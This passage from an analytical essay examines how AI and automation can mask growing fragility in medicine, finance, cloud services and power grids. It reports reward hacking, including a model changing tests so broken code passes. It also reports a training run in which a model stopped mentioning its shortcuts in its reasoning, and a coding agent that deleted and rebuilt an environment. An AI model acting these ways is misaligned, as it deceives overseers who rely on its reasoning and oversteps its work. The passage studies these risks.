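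Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so doctors could become less attentive while using AI and recover after they stop. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data fit anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The measures differ, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one now seems unlikely.

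Even a temporary loss of skill would matter if the AI stopped working while people depended on it. A hospital could often postpone colonoscopies until the system was back, but the operators of a power network would have to take over at once with whatever skill they had left. We can't predict from colonoscopy studies how well those operators would do. The doctors studied also kept practising every day, unlike engineers who see one incident in two years.

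### Similar models acting alike

When many firms use similar models, the models' mistakes can coincide. If three models each fail on 10% of cases, all three fail together on only 0.1% of cases if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on exactly the same cases. Anyone who tests one model at a time will measure a 10% failure rate in both cases.

Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for shared failures in commercial systems that recognise images, text and speech, using 1.7 million data points collected from nine models between 2020 and 2022. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that in every setting they studied, the models failed or succeeded together more often than independent models would have. When one model improved, it mostly helped people whom the others already served well.

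Some of this overlap must arise because some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for any system. But in a test on images of skin, the models' results matched unusually often for darker skin, and researchers found no such racial difference among human dermatologists. The researchers did not know what data the companies had trained on, so they could not say whether shared data was the cause.

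Shared failures are more dangerous in finance, where one firm's sales lower the value of what the others hold. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI amplifies old weaknesses such as high leverage and a shortage of cash, because firms will process the same data in similar ways and act on it very fast. In a VoxEU column the same year, Danielsson and Uthemann suggested that AI could smooth out short-term fluctuations but lead to more extreme events.

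In their model, the threshold at which a crisis begins is proportional to

(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*,

where *μ* is the share of investors that use AI and *p*, which is below 1, is the weight of the others. If *p* is 0.5, a rise in *μ* from 20% to 80% raises the threshold by half, from 0.6 to 0.9. The market can then fall into crisis under conditions that it would once have survived. Better information also has a good effect in the model, since investors make fewer needless runs on sound institutions. But when a run does come, more of them join it. With poor information, some would have misread the situation and stayed.

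AI also has few crises to learn from. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that they occur about once in 43 years and points out that most financial data describes ordinary days. At that rate, ten years of data from one country has a 79% chance of containing no crisis. A model can study other countries and older crises, but those happened in markets with different rules and mostly human traders. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists the danger that firms will rely too much on models because the models perform well. That would be a version of Minsky's argument about calm, with firms becoming too confident in models rather than in borrowers.

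Regulators share the concern but have few measurements of the risk. The Bank of England warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, worry about "vibe trading", in which ordinary investors trade on chatbots' advice, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*.

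No financial crisis has yet tested these warnings. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British firms said that only 2% of their uses of AI made fully autonomous decisions. That share has probably grown since. Even so, the claim that AI calms markets on ordinary days but worsens crises rests mainly on models and on older episodes, such as the withdrawal of trading algorithms when Switzerland stopped capping the franc's value against the euro.

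### Repairs that nobody counts

Automatic repair can keep a service running while the underlying fault gets worse. For example, a website might run on ten copies of a program and need seven of them at any time. Each copy crashes every ten days, and software restarts it within a minute, so there is about one restart a day. Over some months, the fault worsens until each copy lasts only an hour. The software now makes about 240 restarts a day, yet the site is short of copies for only about one second a day. If each copy then lasts only three minutes, the site is short of copies more than a fifth of the time.

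Customers would see almost nothing wrong until late in this process. Anyone who had checked the number of restarts would have seen the trouble months earlier.

Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 is the best-documented recent case of automatic repair going wrong. It began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend, and it put the messaging app Signal out of action for hours, as heise online's *AWS Outage* reports. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the database lost its address:

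1. Several independent programs update the list of addresses at which other software can find the database. One of them met unusual delays and kept retrying.
2. Another program installed a newer list. The slow program then overwrote it with an old one. It had checked that its list was current, but only once, before the delays.
3. The faster program deleted outdated lists, including the old one that was now in use. The database had no address left, and the deletion also blocked every further automatic update.

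Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, and finished 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. By then, the software that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the connections expired before it could finish, and it had to start again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, and engineers had to switch off the automatic removal.

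The AWS disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and more than four-fifths of that time came after engineers had fixed the original fault. This is strong evidence that automation can fail in ways its operators have never rehearsed, but much weaker evidence that fragility had been growing unnoticed. AWS did not blame AI, nor did it say whether delays and retries had become more common beforehand. The timing fault may have been there all along, without getting worse, until chance conditions triggered it.

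AWS argues that it needs the automation because services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of address records. That seems right, and people updating the records by hand would surely make more mistakes. After the outage, the company switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment a health check can remove and to test the recovery of its server-management software.

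AI agents can make larger changes than these programs could. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had interrupted an Amazon cloud service in China for 13 hours the previous December, after it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI. That failure was visible, but evidence that agents' repairs have hidden a worsening fault is harder to find, partly because such repairs leave no outage to investigate.

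### Training against visible failures

Developers can also train an AI in ways that remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. For example, it may change a test so that broken code passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its answers that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't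 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

Someone who read every answer's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had become slightly rarer. Someone who only counted the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. (The 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, so the true totals could differ.)

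The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. But the experiment was small and did not produce any model Google released, and the results might differ with other models or penalties. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help show how general the effect is.

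This is the closest case here to what Christiano described, because the visible sign improved as the problem got worse. It is also the easiest to avoid. Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A railway has the same reason not to punish drivers who report their own mistakes.

### How AI can expose fragility

AI can also find weaknesses that people would have missed. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in 2025, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Removing such flaws reduces the chance of a large failure without a small failure having to happen first.

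AI can also make the most thorough kind of checking much less work. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a flaw in DynamoDB that could have lost customers' data. It took a sequence of at least 35 steps to trigger, so ordinary tests were very unlikely to find it. Engineers found it by writing a precise description of the design and having a program search the possible orders of events. The fault of October 2025 also depended on an unlucky order of events, and a similar check might have caught it if someone had described that part of the system. Writing these descriptions used to take skilled engineers weeks. AI can now quickly write both the descriptions and proofs about them, though people still have to confirm that the description matches the real software.

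Organisations also have information they don't use, such as the records of close encounters between aircraft near Washington before the midair collision of January 2025. AI can read all the reports and detect that the same stretch of airspace keeps appearing in them, but someone still has to change the route.

AI that runs a system often already measures the system's spare capacity. A controller can't balance a power network without knowing the load on each line, so showing operators how much capacity is left takes little extra work. Whether AI hides fragility or reveals it therefore seems to depend less on how well it controls the system than on what its owners ask it to report and whether they use the improved control to run the system closer to its limits.

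### A grid, a market and a cloud service

The five questions about small failures give different answers for three systems that AI might run:

| | AI that stops small overloads on a grid | AI trading that smooths daily prices | Automatic repair of cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a small failure release a stock? | only if overloads prompt upgrades | partly, as small losses make people cut their debts | no |
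| Is there another outlet? | upgrades based on forecasts | capital rules that stay firm in calm periods | not needed |
| Does the response exceed the gain? | if the owner cuts the reserve too far | quite possibly | unclear |
| Do large failures grow out of small ones? | often | sometimes | often |
| Does cost rise more than proportionally? | yes | yes | yes, where many firms share a service |

Preventing small failures on the grid makes sense as long as someone protects the reserve. American grid operators must already hold enough reserve to replace the largest single source of supply that could fail, and a year with few failures doesn't reduce that requirement. But the rule has to cover the right kind of margin. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 because the voltage rose too high, not because they ran short of generating capacity.

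Suppose AI trading halves everyday volatility but leaves rare shocks unchanged. If capital requirements are based on recent volatility, they would fall and banks could borrow more, so the same shock would ruin more of them. A capital requirement that doesn't fall in calm periods would limit this borrowing directly. That is a better remedy than making daily prices more volatile again, which would also hurt careful investors.

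Letting more cloud servers crash would do little good. The backlog that prolonged Amazon's outage built up during the outage, not in the quiet months before it, so earlier small failures would not have reduced it. They might have given engineers practice at clearing a backlog, but a drill can do that with less harm. The bigger danger is that companies come to depend on a service that almost never fails, as Google's engineers did with Chubby.

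### What operators could record

None of the five mechanisms would show up in a record of outages until late. Four other records could reveal them sooner:

- Margin, at its lowest point each day. An average can mislead, because a network with a typical reserve of 20% may still drop to 3% for ten minutes every evening. Operators could also record the largest shock the system could have taken at that moment.
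- Corrections made by the automation, including retries and restarts that worked. The total matters less than the trend, since 240 restarts a day may be normal for one service and a sign of serious trouble in another.
- Near misses, with a note of what stopped each one. If the same last defence keeps saving the system, the others have probably stopped working.
- Recovery without the automation, meaning how long people take to restore the service by hand and which steps they can't do.

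Records of near misses are the ones outsiders see least. AWS promises a public account when a failure has a broad and significant impact on customers, but that promise doesn't cover failures that nearly had such an impact. Airlines already learn from one another's close calls, and cloud companies and banks could do something similar, although they would worry about helping competitors and attackers.

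Recovery without the automation takes the most effort to measure, because people have to practise it. A cloud company can switch off one repair program at a quiet time and time its engineers as they make the repairs themselves. A hospital could keep some colonoscopies free of AI to maintain and measure its doctors' skills. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in their detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 825 unaided examinations before the change and 825 after. Many hospitals would take years to do that many, so they would have to pool their results.
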